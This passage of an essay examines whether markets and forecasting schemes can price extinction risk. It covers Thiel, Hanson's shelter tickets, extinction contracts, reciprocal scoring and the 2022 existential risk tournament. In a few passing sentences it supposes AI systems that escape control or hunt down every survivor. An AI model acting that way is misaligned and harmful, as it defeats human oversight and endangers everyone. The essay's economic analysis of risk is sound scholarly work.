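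The figures in the first column may be much too optimistic. The data behind them contain no sudden loss of even 10%, so the odds of losing half come almost entirely from the shape of the curve that Pindyck and Wang assumed. For any α, that curve also assigns zero probability to a loss of exactly 100%, so their method could not have detected a fear of extinction even if every investor had felt one.

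Hanson accepted that speculators wouldn't price extinction, since it would destroy all assets and investors. But he asked how likely extinction could be if there was almost no chance of losing 95% of capital. He also conceded that very large disasters might not follow the same curve as small ones, but said anyone who thought so should expect to profit from options that pay in huge disasters, much the same challenge as Cowen's.

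His question works well for wars, pandemics and asteroids, which vary widely in size. For every asteroid that could kill everyone, there should be many more that would kill only some people. The question is weaker against someone who fears AI, because an AI system that could kill 95% of humanity, and had the goal of doing so, could probably kill the rest. Someone with that fear might expect very few outcomes between an ordinary crash and extinction.

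### Thiel's one-in-ten share

*The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, an essay by the technology investor Peter Thiel in the Hoover Institution's journal (2008), explains why investors might sensibly ignore the possibility of an apocalypse. Thiel argued that an investor who prepares for one misses good opportunities if it doesn't come and has nothing if it does. A fund manager, for example, gains nothing by worrying about a nuclear war that would leave no funds or fund managers.

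Thiel uses "secular apocalypse" to mean any future in which capitalism fails, which includes extinction but also wars and crises that drive rich countries into fascism or anarchy. People would survive many of these futures, but their shares might become worthless.

Thiel imagines a business that will be worth $100 a share if globalisation succeeds, and he gives that a one in ten chance. If it fails, the outcome is too terrible to consider. In theory the share should cost $10, but it will be worth $100 in every world where investors survive. Thiel asks whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, and perhaps anything up to $100.

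Suppose an investor thinks the world has a one in ten chance of surviving, and a share will be worth $100 if it does. How much she should pay for the share depends on what she would otherwise do with the money. If she would spend it on a holiday this year, she should pay about $10, because she is sure to enjoy the holiday and has only a one in ten chance of enjoying the $100. If she would leave it in a bank account, she should pay almost $100 (ignoring interest), because both the share and the account would be worthless after an apocalypse, and the share would leave her better off if the world survives. Fear of extinction therefore gives her a reason to save less, which might affect interest rates, but no reason to move her savings out of shares. If interest rates don't change, share prices can be the same whether all investors expect extinction or none have ever thought of it.

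Insurers are in a similar position. Thiel notes that a company insuring against global catastrophe keeps much of its premium in any world where its investors survive, whether or not it charged enough for the risk. In a quiet year it keeps the whole premium. After a disaster like the attacks of September 2001, it can raise its prices, and after a nuclear explosion in a city, the government would probably help. Only a catastrophe that left no working market or government would ruin it, and then there might be nobody left to make a claim. Thiel found it striking that Warren Buffett had moved so heavily into insurance.

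Thiel also suggested that extreme share prices might be an indirect sign of danger. He thought people may have paid so much for internet shares in 1999 because they saw no future anywhere else. This is much harder to believe, because ordinary greed and excitement also explain high prices, and Thiel himself warned that nobody can test a thought experiment like his. If both calm and wild prices are consistent with a high risk of collapse, neither is evidence of it.

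He also observed that investors who predict catastrophe have been wrong for so long that most have lost their money and no longer affect prices. Suppose pessimists start with half of all wealth and earn 2% a year in safe assets, while everyone else earns 7% in shares. After thirty years without a catastrophe, the pessimists own about 19%. This would happen even if they had been right about the odds every year, because people can only observe markets where the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

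### Disasters that do affect share returns

People survive most economic disasters, and these disasters seem to affect share prices. After inflation, US shares returned about 7% a year from 1889 to 1978, while government bills returned only 0.8%. Economists struggled to explain the gap because a standard model of cautious investors accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of it.

In *The Equity Risk Premium*, Rietz (1988) added a rare crash to the model. If the economy had a one in a thousand chance each year of producing only half its normal output, investors with a risk aversion γ of 6.75 would want shares to return about 6.3 percentage points more than bills. This would explain high returns in years without a crash, because shareholders had been "compensated for the crashes that happened not to occur."

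Many economists thought Rietz's crashes were too large or too frequent to be realistic. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, checked this against data from 35 countries. He counted 60 falls of 15% or more in output per person, or a 1.7% chance per country each year. The average fall was 29%, and the largest, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, was 64%. With disasters of this size and frequency, his model came close to the actual gap between returns on shares and bills. Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, found that the model still fitted the average gap using data on 28 countries for consumption and 40 for output.

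The match doesn't prove that fear of disaster causes the gap. Barro's model treats each disaster as a single sudden drop, but the real ones took years, and investors can adjust to a slow decline in ways they can't to a sudden one. His list is still a useful check on Hanson's first column. Output per person fell by more than half in eight of the 60 cases. At that rate, a country would have about a 37% chance of such a fall in two centuries. Hanson's figure for losing half of capital was 1.6 in 100,000. The two aren't strictly comparable, since Barro's cases cover output over several years in many countries and Hanson's figure covers a sudden loss of capital in America. Even so, such a large difference suggests that six calm decades of American share prices are a poor guide to the worst that can happen.

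A short calculation shows why investors would demand extra for the risk of a depression but not for the risk of extinction. Let p be the yearly chance of a disaster, b the fraction that shares lose in it, and v the value of a dollar afterwards compared with an ordinary dollar. If bonds keep their value, investors are indifferent between the two when shares return

(1 − p + p · v) / (1 − p + p · v · (1 − b))

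times as much as bonds in years without a disaster. With a γ of 3, halving people's spending makes a dollar eight times as valuable. A 1% yearly chance of such a disaster, in which shares also halve, therefore adds 3.9 percentage points to the yearly return on shares. For extinction, v is zero, the expression equals 1, and the extra return is nothing.

The result changes abruptly when a disaster stops just short of extinction. By the same reasoning, a dollar would be worth 8,000 times as much after a disaster that destroyed 95% of everything, so even a one in a million yearly chance of one would add about three quarters of a point to the extra return on shares over bonds. In theory, markets should be extremely sensitive to such disasters, which would support Hanson. But the calculation assumes that the government still pays its bonds and somebody still enforces contracts. If bonds lost as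 much as shares, the extra return would again be zero. A 95% loss would very likely be an apocalypse in Thiel's sense, so the lack of any sign of it in share prices isn't much more reassuring than the lack of any sign of extinction.

### The price of an extinction contract

A prediction market could ask about extinction directly. An extinction contract would have a YES share that pays $1 if humanity dies out by the end of 2050 and a NO share that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader with credence p values the two at

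YES: p · v(doom)

NO: (1 − p) · v(survival).

Since v(doom) is zero, YES is worth nothing to a trader whatever p is, while NO pays in every outcome where anyone can be paid. Someone who gives extinction a 90% chance and has $1,000 in her trading account does better by buying NO at 97 cents than by leaving the money there. She gains $31 if the world survives, and if it doesn't, she loses nothing she could have used. She therefore makes the same trade as the most optimistic trader in the market, and both push the price of YES towards zero.

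Lost interest can keep traders from correcting an inflated price on a long-term extinction contract. Prediction market sites create a YES and a NO share together in return for $1, which they hold until the contract settles. If a savings account pays 4% a year, a dollar due in 24 years is worth only 39 cents today, so nobody should pay more than that for NO. A trader who creates a pair and keeps the NO share must therefore sell the YES share for at least 61 cents to break even. If a few people are buying YES at 20 cents as a joke or a gesture, she would lose money by creating shares to sell to them. The price might then stay at 20 cents for years even if nobody gives extinction a 20% chance. On a contract that settles in a year, lost interest deters this trade only when YES sells for less than about 4 cents. If the site pays interest on the money it holds, the deterrent disappears.

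A buyer might also hope to sell a YES share for more when other people become frightened, but the last owner would hold a share that can never pay out.

### Play money and good faith

On Manifold, where people bet with play money, contracts about human extinction have traded well above zero. Winnings there buy little except standing on the site, so a user gives up very little by buying YES to state her opinion. A user who could profit by betting against her would have to wait years for a small amount of play money, and may prefer to bet on an election. Metaculus, which awards points rather than money, asks forecasters to give their true beliefs on questions like extinction, even though forecasting 0% would earn them more points if they survived. These numbers are useful, but they are closer to opinion poll results than to market prices.

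The interest-free loans that Manifold has offered on bets change the incentives on both sides. Suppose a pessimist stakes 100 units on YES and the site immediately lends her 100 units to use elsewhere. She has to repay the loan only if the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet costs her 50 units on average if her credence is 50%, but only 1 unit if it is 99%. As in a prepaid bet, the cost now depends on what she believes. She still has nothing to win, though, so the loan makes a sincere bet cheaper without rewarding it. It also makes it cheaper to bet on NO, since optimists no longer have to tie up their play money for years to earn a few units. Loans could therefore move the price either way.

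None of this gives a real-money trader a reason to buy YES. People who want a price for extinction itself have had to consider other designs, such as tickets to a refuge or panels that score forecasts with hindsight.

### Contracts on events that might end the world

Few people trade on extinction, but many trade on wars, pandemics and AI policy. If such an event could end humanity, the same problem distorts its price, though less severely.

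Suppose a nuclear exchange has a 10% chance of happening before a contract on it settles, and half of all such exchanges would end humanity. Of 100 possible futures, 90 have no exchange, five have an exchange that some people survive, and five have an exchange that nobody survives. A YES share pays out in only five of the 95 futures with survivors. A trader whose money is already in her account ignores the five futures without survivors, so YES is worth 5/95 of a dollar to her, or about 5.3 cents, and she would sell at 10 cents.

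In general, YES is worth

(chance of the event) × (chance of survival if it happens) / (overall chance of survival),

which is the probability of the event given that humanity survives. The next table keeps the chance of an exchange at 10% and assumes that nothing else threatens humanity.

| Share of exchanges that would end humanity | Price of a $1 YES share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 cents |
| 1% | 9.9 cents |
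| 10% | 9.1 cents |
| 50% | 5.3 cents |
| 90% | 1.1 cents |
| 100% | 0 cents |

The deadlier an event is, the more its market price understates its probability. Someone who read the 1.1-cent price as a probability would think a war with a 90% chance of killing everyone was only one-ninth as likely as it really is.

Prices can also be too high when an event would make people safer. This is why the pessimist in Lermen's example would pay up to 18 cents for a contract on a moratorium she thought had a 10% chance of happening.

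These distortions add to the usual one, which comes from changes in how much people value money. If survivors of the nuclear exchange would value a dollar three times as much as before, the price rises from 5.3 cents to about 14. If they would value it a tenth as much, the price falls to about half a cent. The currency matters too. An Australian who expects her own country to keep functioning after a war between other powers might want a contract that pays in Australian dollars, because US dollars could be worth very little.

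### How much the distortion matters

The price will be 5.3 cents only if enough traders reason this way. Most people don't expect to die with everyone else before their bets settle, and they bet as they would on anything else. The few who do consider extinction gain little by adjusting their bets for it. If the chance of extinction within a year is 3%, then even for an event that would remove the danger entirely, the adjustment would raise a 10-cent price to only about 10.3 cents. Traders could easily make larger errors than that in guessing how an event affects the risk of extinction. For example, a new AI safety law might be a sign that governments are acting in time, or that something has already frightened them.

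Timing also limits the distortion, which arises only if extinction comes before the payout or soon after it. Suppose a contract asks whether an AI system will pass some test by 2030, and passing means extinction in 2035. The winners have five years to spend their money, so the price should be about right. But if extinction comes three weeks after the contract settles, the money is worth only what people can do with it in that time.

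The 50% in the example is also very high for a real nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors somewhere. But a contract can go unpaid even if humanity survives. If half of all nuclear exchanges would destroy the trading site or the banks that hold its money, the calculation still gives 5.3 cents. This case is closer to Thiel's apocalypse than to extinction, and it probably matters more for contracts that people actually trade.

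The argument wrongly treats extinction as if the trader got her stake back, when she gives up the money on the day she bets. Someone who expects the world to end would rather spend the money than hold YES, NO or cash. The calculation shows how to choose between the shares once her money is on the site, but gives her no reason to put it there.

### Markets that only survivors can check

In 2010 a group of astronomers and philosophers that included Bostrom described a related problem in estimating risks from history, which they called the "anthropic shadow". If an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to count it. People therefore see only histories that their ancestors survived, and may conclude that the worst disasters are rarer than they are.

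Philosophers still argue about whether and how people should correct for the anthropic shadow, which concerns what they can learn from the past. Prices are distorted either way, because the price of a contract depends on what traders can be paid in the future. Even a trader who rejects the anthropic shadow would have no reason to bet on a future in which nobody can collect.

Both problems affect any check of whether a market's prices were accurate. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds, the nuclear contract trades at 5.3 cents in each. A nuclear exchange happens in 100 of them and kills everyone in 50. Historians in the 950 surviving worlds pool their records and find that 50 of those worlds had an exchange, or 5.3%. They conclude that the market was exactly right, although an exchange happened in 10% of all 1,000 worlds.

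Rietz's crashes that never happened are a milder case. Someone who studies only American share prices is studying an economy that came through both world wars without massive destruction at home. Barro could correct for this by including less lucky countries that still kept accounts. Nobody can do the same for extinction, because we have no records from other planets.

### Reading a low price

The table shows which credences would fit a price of 2 cents for a YES share on different kinds of event, ignoring interest and trading costs.

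| The contract pays if | Credences that fit a price of 2 cents | What an onlooker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | Any | Nothing about how likely extinction is. The 2 cents come from jokes, gestures or hopes of resale |
| A survivable catastrophe happens | 2% if a dollar keeps its value, 0.7% if it is worth three times as much afterwards, 17% if it is worth a tenth as much | Traders think it unlikely, unless they expect money to become nearly useless |
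| An event happens that might end humanity | 2% if it never would, 3.9% if it would half the time, 17% if it would nine times in ten | Traders think it unlikely that the event will happen and leave survivors. They may still think the deadly version likely |
| An event happens that makes extinction less likely | Slightly below 2% | Traders think it unlikely |

High share prices and cheap puts are decent evidence that investors don't expect a depression or a long war in which the exchanges stay open, because investors who expected either could profit by betting on it. They are weak evidence about a collapse that would close the exchanges. On their own, they are no evidence about a sudden extinction. A pessimist can't cite them as support either, because investors who thought extinction impossible would pay the same prices.

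## Contracts and scoring methods that do not wait for the end

Nobody could collect on a contract that pays out if humanity goes extinct, so some people have proposed alternatives. Hanson suggested selling places in a shelter. Others would settle bets by counting near misses, or by asking people in 2100 how large the danger had been. Researchers have also designed ways to pay forecasters immediately, based on how their answers compare with other people's.

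### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson wanted traders to be able to buy something that would stay valuable until as close to the end as possible. *Refuge Markets* describes tickets to a shelter, which might be in a mine with years of food and power. The shelter would always house forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten people who knew how to run it, and thirty amateurs. It would open every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. The operator would auction tickets years ahead, and people could then trade them.

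Few people want to spend six months in a mine for its own sake, so the price of a shelter ticket should rise when they become more afraid. But it would also rise if they became richer or if interest rates fell. To correct for this, Hanson proposes in *Compare Refuge, Resort* to sell tickets to a cheap hotel beside each shelter as well. The hotel would be just as basic but offer little protection, so the number of hotel tickets that people will swap for one shelter ticket would indicate the danger. He mentions a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people alive for four years, or just under $14,000 per person per year. Ticket sales wouldn't cover the whole cost, so somebody would have to subsidise the scheme for the information and the better chance of human survival.

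A shelter ticket, unlike an extinction contract, is useful to its last owner, because it gives them a place in a shelter. Traders who would hate to live underground can still buy tickets, because they can resell them to people who wouldn't mind.

A shelter ticket is worth the value of the hotel stay plus

(chance of disaster) × (chance that the shelter saves its holder) × (value of surviving there).

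The second term counts only disasters that would have killed her outside. The next table assumes that a hotel ticket is worth $5,000.

| Chance of disaster during the stay | Chance the shelter saves her | Value to her of surviving there | Price of a shelter ticket | Hotel tickets per shelter ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | $1 million | $10,000 | 2 |
| 10% | 5% | $1 million | $10,000 | 2 |
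| 10% | 50% | $100,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| 10% | 50% | $1 million | $55,000 | 11 |
| 50% | 0% | $1 million | $5,000 | 1 |

The price is the same in the top three rows, although the chance of disaster is ten times higher in two of them than in the third. To work out that chance from the price, an onlooker would need to know how good the shelter is and how much its buyers want to live in the world that is left. With only thirty places for sale, the price would depend mostly on a few rich or very frightened people.

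In the bottom row, the shelter is useless, so a ticket costs no more than a hotel room even though disaster is as likely as not. Someone who expects an AI to hunt down every survivor has no reason to pay extra for a mine. Ticket prices could therefore reflect fear of a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but not of an event that no shelter could withstand. Hanson suggested building several grades of shelter to show how bad a disaster traders expect, but this doesn't help with a disaster that even the best shelter couldn't withstand.

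Comparing two prices is more informative than reading one, because the unknown quantities may cancel out. Hanson's example is a plan to cool the climate artificially. If a ticket valid only if the plan goes ahead costs 1.5 hotel tickets, and one valid only if it doesn't costs 2, traders seem to think the plan would halve the danger. However, governments might adopt the plan only if the climate was already in serious trouble, which would make the plan look more dangerous than it is. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with face masks. Forecasters may expect more deaths in a year with a mask mandate than in one without, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is bad.

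One of Hanson's readers objected that powerful people would seize the places as soon as war looked likely. Hanson later answered that prices are still useful if there is a substantial chance the operator will honour the tickets. If that chance is 50% whatever the government does, both premiums over the hotel price halve, and they can still be used to compare policies.

### Near misses

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about risks to humanity's survival, accepts in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that shelter tickets might solve the problem of collecting winnings, but he objects that a rational bettor on such a risk makes money only if the disaster happens. People who overestimate the danger gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing before the disaster. Even then they may not suffer for their mistake unless the shelters honour their tickets and everyone outside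 fares worse. If the true risk is 1% a year, a trader who treats it as zero has about a 60% chance of going fifty years without the disaster happening.

This is slightly too strong, since a ticket holder can also profit by selling when other people become more worried. But she is then betting on how worried they will become, and they may be as wrong as she is.

Armstrong would rather have people bet on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident with nuclear weapons or biotechnology. People survive these events, and the events happen repeatedly, so both excessive optimists and excessive pessimists lose money.

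To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from the number of near misses, we need to know how often a near miss would become a catastrophe. For meteors, we can work this out roughly from geometry. The circle inside the Moon's orbit has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc, so about one in 3,600 meteors that pass through it would hit us, ignoring gravity. If traders expected 36 large meteors to pass through it in a century, the chance of an impact would be about 1%. Nobody can do a similar calculation for wars between nuclear powers, let alone for AI systems that escape and get caught. Even if a market forecast the number of escapes perfectly, people could still disagree about whether one in ten or one in a million would have killed everyone.

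### Asking people in 2100

A pessimist can win money in a world that survives if the bet is about how large the danger was. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, the organiser promises to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences that exist what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse by 2075. The market stood at 38%. Bettors on either side can be paid, because the market settles only if there are people left to ask. Someone who thinks humanity will survive by luck can bet that the panel will agree.

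One user predicted enormous hindsight bias in the poll, because people who know how something turned out tend to think that outcome was always likely. Another replied that people have estimated how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was without much of this bias. The first user also noted that if advanced AI always kills everyone, the poll can take place only in a world where nobody has built it, so the panel would have no experience of what it was judging.

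Even a panel without hindsight bias can go wrong. Suppose people today think the chance of doom is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, which makes 50% overall. Survival is nine times as likely if the chance is 10%, so survivors should favor that figure by nine to one. If the panel doesn't set aside its own survival, it will put the chance at 18%. Traders who foresee this will bet on 18%, even if they all believe 50%.

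Another Manifold user tried to remove this bias in the market *If humanity survives this century*. The panel would express its view as two numbers, alpha and beta, which work roughly like counts of past survivals and past failures. The chance of survival is alpha / (alpha + beta). A panel with no information might start with 1 and 1, or 50%. If humanity survived, the panel would add one to alpha and say 67%. The market therefore subtracts one from alpha before settling, which brings the answer back to 50%.

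The subtraction works if the panel has counted its own survival exactly once. If the panel has already corrected for its survival, subtracting again would cut the chance of survival in the example to zero. The survivors will also know why they survived. If a particular safety technique worked, they will find it hard to ignore that when judging what people should have believed before anyone invented it.

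Traders also have to wait a long time for payment. At 4% interest, a dollar due in 2100 was worth about 5 cents in 2023, and most of the traders will be dead before it is paid. To shorten the wait, Fox suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. He calls this indirect and imperfect, but thinks it may be the best method available. A market that settled on 2035 prices would at least pay traders within their lifetimes.

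### Paying forecasters to predict each other

If later opinion can settle a bet, perhaps other people's current opinion can too. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. In one of his examples about disasters, a manager asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and will pay her for accuracy only after the quarter ends. Her best answer is 0%, because she gets paid only if the firm survives.

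Reciprocal scoring avoids this by paying her before the quarter ends. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Suppose the five members of one group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 20%, so their median is 1%. If everyone in the other group starts with $100 and loses $1 for each squared percentage point of distance from that median, someone who says 2% gets $99 and someone who says 10% gets $19.

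A forecaster who thinks the other group is skilled and honest will expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best guess at the truth is also her best guess at the median. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If they know that one of the three always works hard, and that hard work leads everyone to the same figure, only 500 million remains stable. Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on an answer beforehand,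 so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping the groups anonymous to each other.

They tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers, such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. After excluding people who failed checks or rushed, they had 1,284 online participants, randomly divided into three groups. Members of the first group could win $100 by coming closest to the actual outcomes. Members of the second could win $100 by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. Members of the third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

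People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as people who predicted the events, and both did better than the lottery group. The median scores were −0.52, −0.53 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better and one unit is the spread of scores in the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes participants thought possible, the group that predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did slightly worse than the group that predicted events.

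That is a good result for short-range questions, but Lehmann points out that the participants weren't predicting each other. They were amateurs predicting superforecasters, whose answers they could reasonably treat as a stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters had been promised prizes for being right about the events, but on a question about extinction nobody ever gets a prize for being right.

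In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect US deaths from Covid. The teams gave fairly similar answers. The study showed that the method is practical, but it couldn't test whether the answers were right, because nobody can rerun the pandemic with different policies.

### Answers that are more common than people expected

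In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed a different payment, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. It asks each person for her own answer and for the share of people who will give each answer. Most of her reward depends on

log [(share who gave her answer) / (share that people predicted)].

Suppose the question is whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. Everyone predicts that 20% of respondents will say yes, but 30% do. Each "yes" scores log(30/20), or +0.41, and each "no" scores log(70/80), or −0.13. A second, smaller part of the reward goes to people who accurately predicted the percentage giving each answer.

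Rewarding answers that prove more common than people predicted encourages honesty if people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose forecasters are asked whether they have seen some worrying evidence. Either 20% or 40% of them have, and everyone starts out thinking the two equally likely. Someone who has seen it will expect about 33% of the others to have seen it too, while someone who hasn't will expect about 29%. The average prediction will fall between those figures, so forecasters who have seen the evidence expect "yes" to be more common than predicted, and those who haven't expect the same of "no". Each does best by telling the truth, provided that everyone else does.

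Few experiments have tested this reasoning. According to Lehmann, most researchers told people that honesty would earn them the most but didn't explain the scoring. That assurance does work. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked how much of their earnings they would give to charity said 77% when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the money was real. A group that answered hypothetically but was told that honesty paid said 47%. In another experiment, people received no such assurance and only saw their scores as they went along. Over time, they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. That is better evidence for the serum itself, but it concerns people's own memories, not the future.

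A study of long-range energy prices is closer to the problem of extinction, and its scores made little sense. Experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have received high scores, while those who expected a rise in between would have received negative scores, even though no outcome could make the middle forecast worse than both of the others.

People can also learn to cheat such systems. Gao and colleagues had online workers repeatedly play a simpler game that paid them for matching each other's reports. The players soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, and were less honest than people paid a flat fee. But their task took no effort, since they only had to report what they had seen. In a more recent experiment, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained the rewards fully and let people do extra work to get more evidence. People betting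 on each other's answers did more of this work than people with no incentive, but less than people betting on the real outcome.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies the same idea to a market. Forecasters give their forecasts one at a time, after seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the final forecast is used in place of the outcome, and earlier forecasters are paid for moving the market towards that forecast.

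Suppose the market is at 10% when Anna arrives, and she moves it to 20%. If the final forecast is r, she receives

r · log(20/10) + (1 − r) · log(80/90),

multiplied by a stake of, say, $100. She gains about $13 if the market closes at 30%, and loses about $8 if it closes at 5%.

The final forecaster has seen everyone's reports and has some information of her own, so she should be the best informed. But Anna might try to mislead her. To prevent this, the last few forecasters get a flat fee, so several others forecast after anyone paid by the formula. If they bring enough new information, a false report from Anna will have little effect on where the market closes. Because the market ends at random, nobody can know that she is one of the last. With a 2% chance of closing after each forecast, the market would last 50 forecasts on average. If everyone repeated the current figure, nobody would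 move the market and the formula would pay nothing.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is stable under these rules, assuming that forecasters start from the same prior beliefs and that their information is independent once the truth is fixed. Both assumptions look doubtful for extinction. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, optimists and pessimists understood each other's arguments, yet their estimates still differed more than a hundredfold, which suggests they started from different priors. People on both sides have also mostly read the same essays, so their information is probably not independent.

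Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment, but others have tested simpler versions. In a 2020 randomised trial, Ahlstrom-Vij asked people to estimate the share of black balls in an urn from their own draws and a market price. Markets that settled on their own closing price did as well as ordinary ones. But many participants failed a test of whether they understood the rules, so they may not have noticed which kind of market they were in. In 2012, Slamka and colleagues compared three self-settling designs with an ordinary market, using only 78 people. All three did slightly worse than the ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

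Newer proposals also try to bring the reasons for a forecast into the market. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) suggests a play-money market where experts share what they know in a chat, and a random draw, weighted by the final price, picks the winning side. *Evidence Markets* (2026) lets traders submit evidence, but warns that the usual guarantees of honesty fail when the people who check the evidence have also bet on the result. Lehmann advises against relying on any of these methods for science, policy or business yet, because there is little evidence for them and most people can't understand how they would be paid.

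### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried reciprocal scoring on questions about extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and reasons. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The tournament also awarded prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast well.

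The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. It reported that the median expert gave catastrophe from any cause a 20% chance by 2100 and extinction 6%, while superforecasters gave about 9% and 1%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

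The next table gives the medians for AI, both for each whole group and for the fifth of its members who were best at predicting other people's forecasts.

| AI causes | All superforecasters | All AI experts | Best-predicting superforecasters | Best-predicting AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.46% | 0.5% |
| A catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.82% | 3% |
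| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.002% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.088% | 0.24% |

*The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped experts and superforecasters would converge on good estimates after talking to each other. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where no outcome would soon prove them wrong.

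The last two columns are only weak evidence for the optimists, although the people who understood others best were the least worried. The last column includes only five AI experts. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting each other, and they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar notes some evidence that people who predict others well also forecast near events well, but nobody knows whether that extends to distant ones.

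Another, simpler explanation is that when most people give low numbers, an optimist who assumes others think as he does will score well, whether or not he is right about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Prelec's method relies on this tendency, and optimists presumably have it too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked the near-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so it did not settle which group to trust either.

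### When the minority is right

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that reciprocal scoring would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only modestly and only for the next one to five years, because so many lives are at stake. That seems reasonable when the crowd is roughly right and needs a reason to work harder, but it is less reassuring if the crowd is wrong.

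Suppose an engineer has seen confidential tests that convince her the risk of extinction is 40%, and she expects the other group's median to be 2%. Reciprocal scoring rewards her for answering 2%. Karger, Monrad and colleagues would handle private information with large teams that share what they find. If each of fifty people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This works for an article in an obscure language, but not for secret test results or an argument that the others have already heard and rejected.

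The tournament let people in her position state their own view separately, so she could have given 40% as her own forecast and 2% as her prediction of everyone else's. Only the 2% would have affected her reciprocal score, so she would have scored the same if she had changed her own forecast to 90% to make a point or 1% to look respectable.

The truth serum is better for people with minority views, because a view held by 30% scores well if people expected only 20%. But the dispute about AI is so public that forecasters may have a good idea of how many pessimists there are. If everyone predicts that 20% will say yes and 20% do, both answers score zero. If people expect 30% because pessimists are vocal, the 20% who say yes lose points, however good their reasons are.

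In a self-settling market with the same $100 stake as Anna's, the engineer could move the forecast from 2% to 40%. If later forecasters moved it back to 2%, she would lose about $42. If she convinced them and the market closed at 40%, she would gain about $90. Someone equally persuasive whose claims were made up would gain the same amount.
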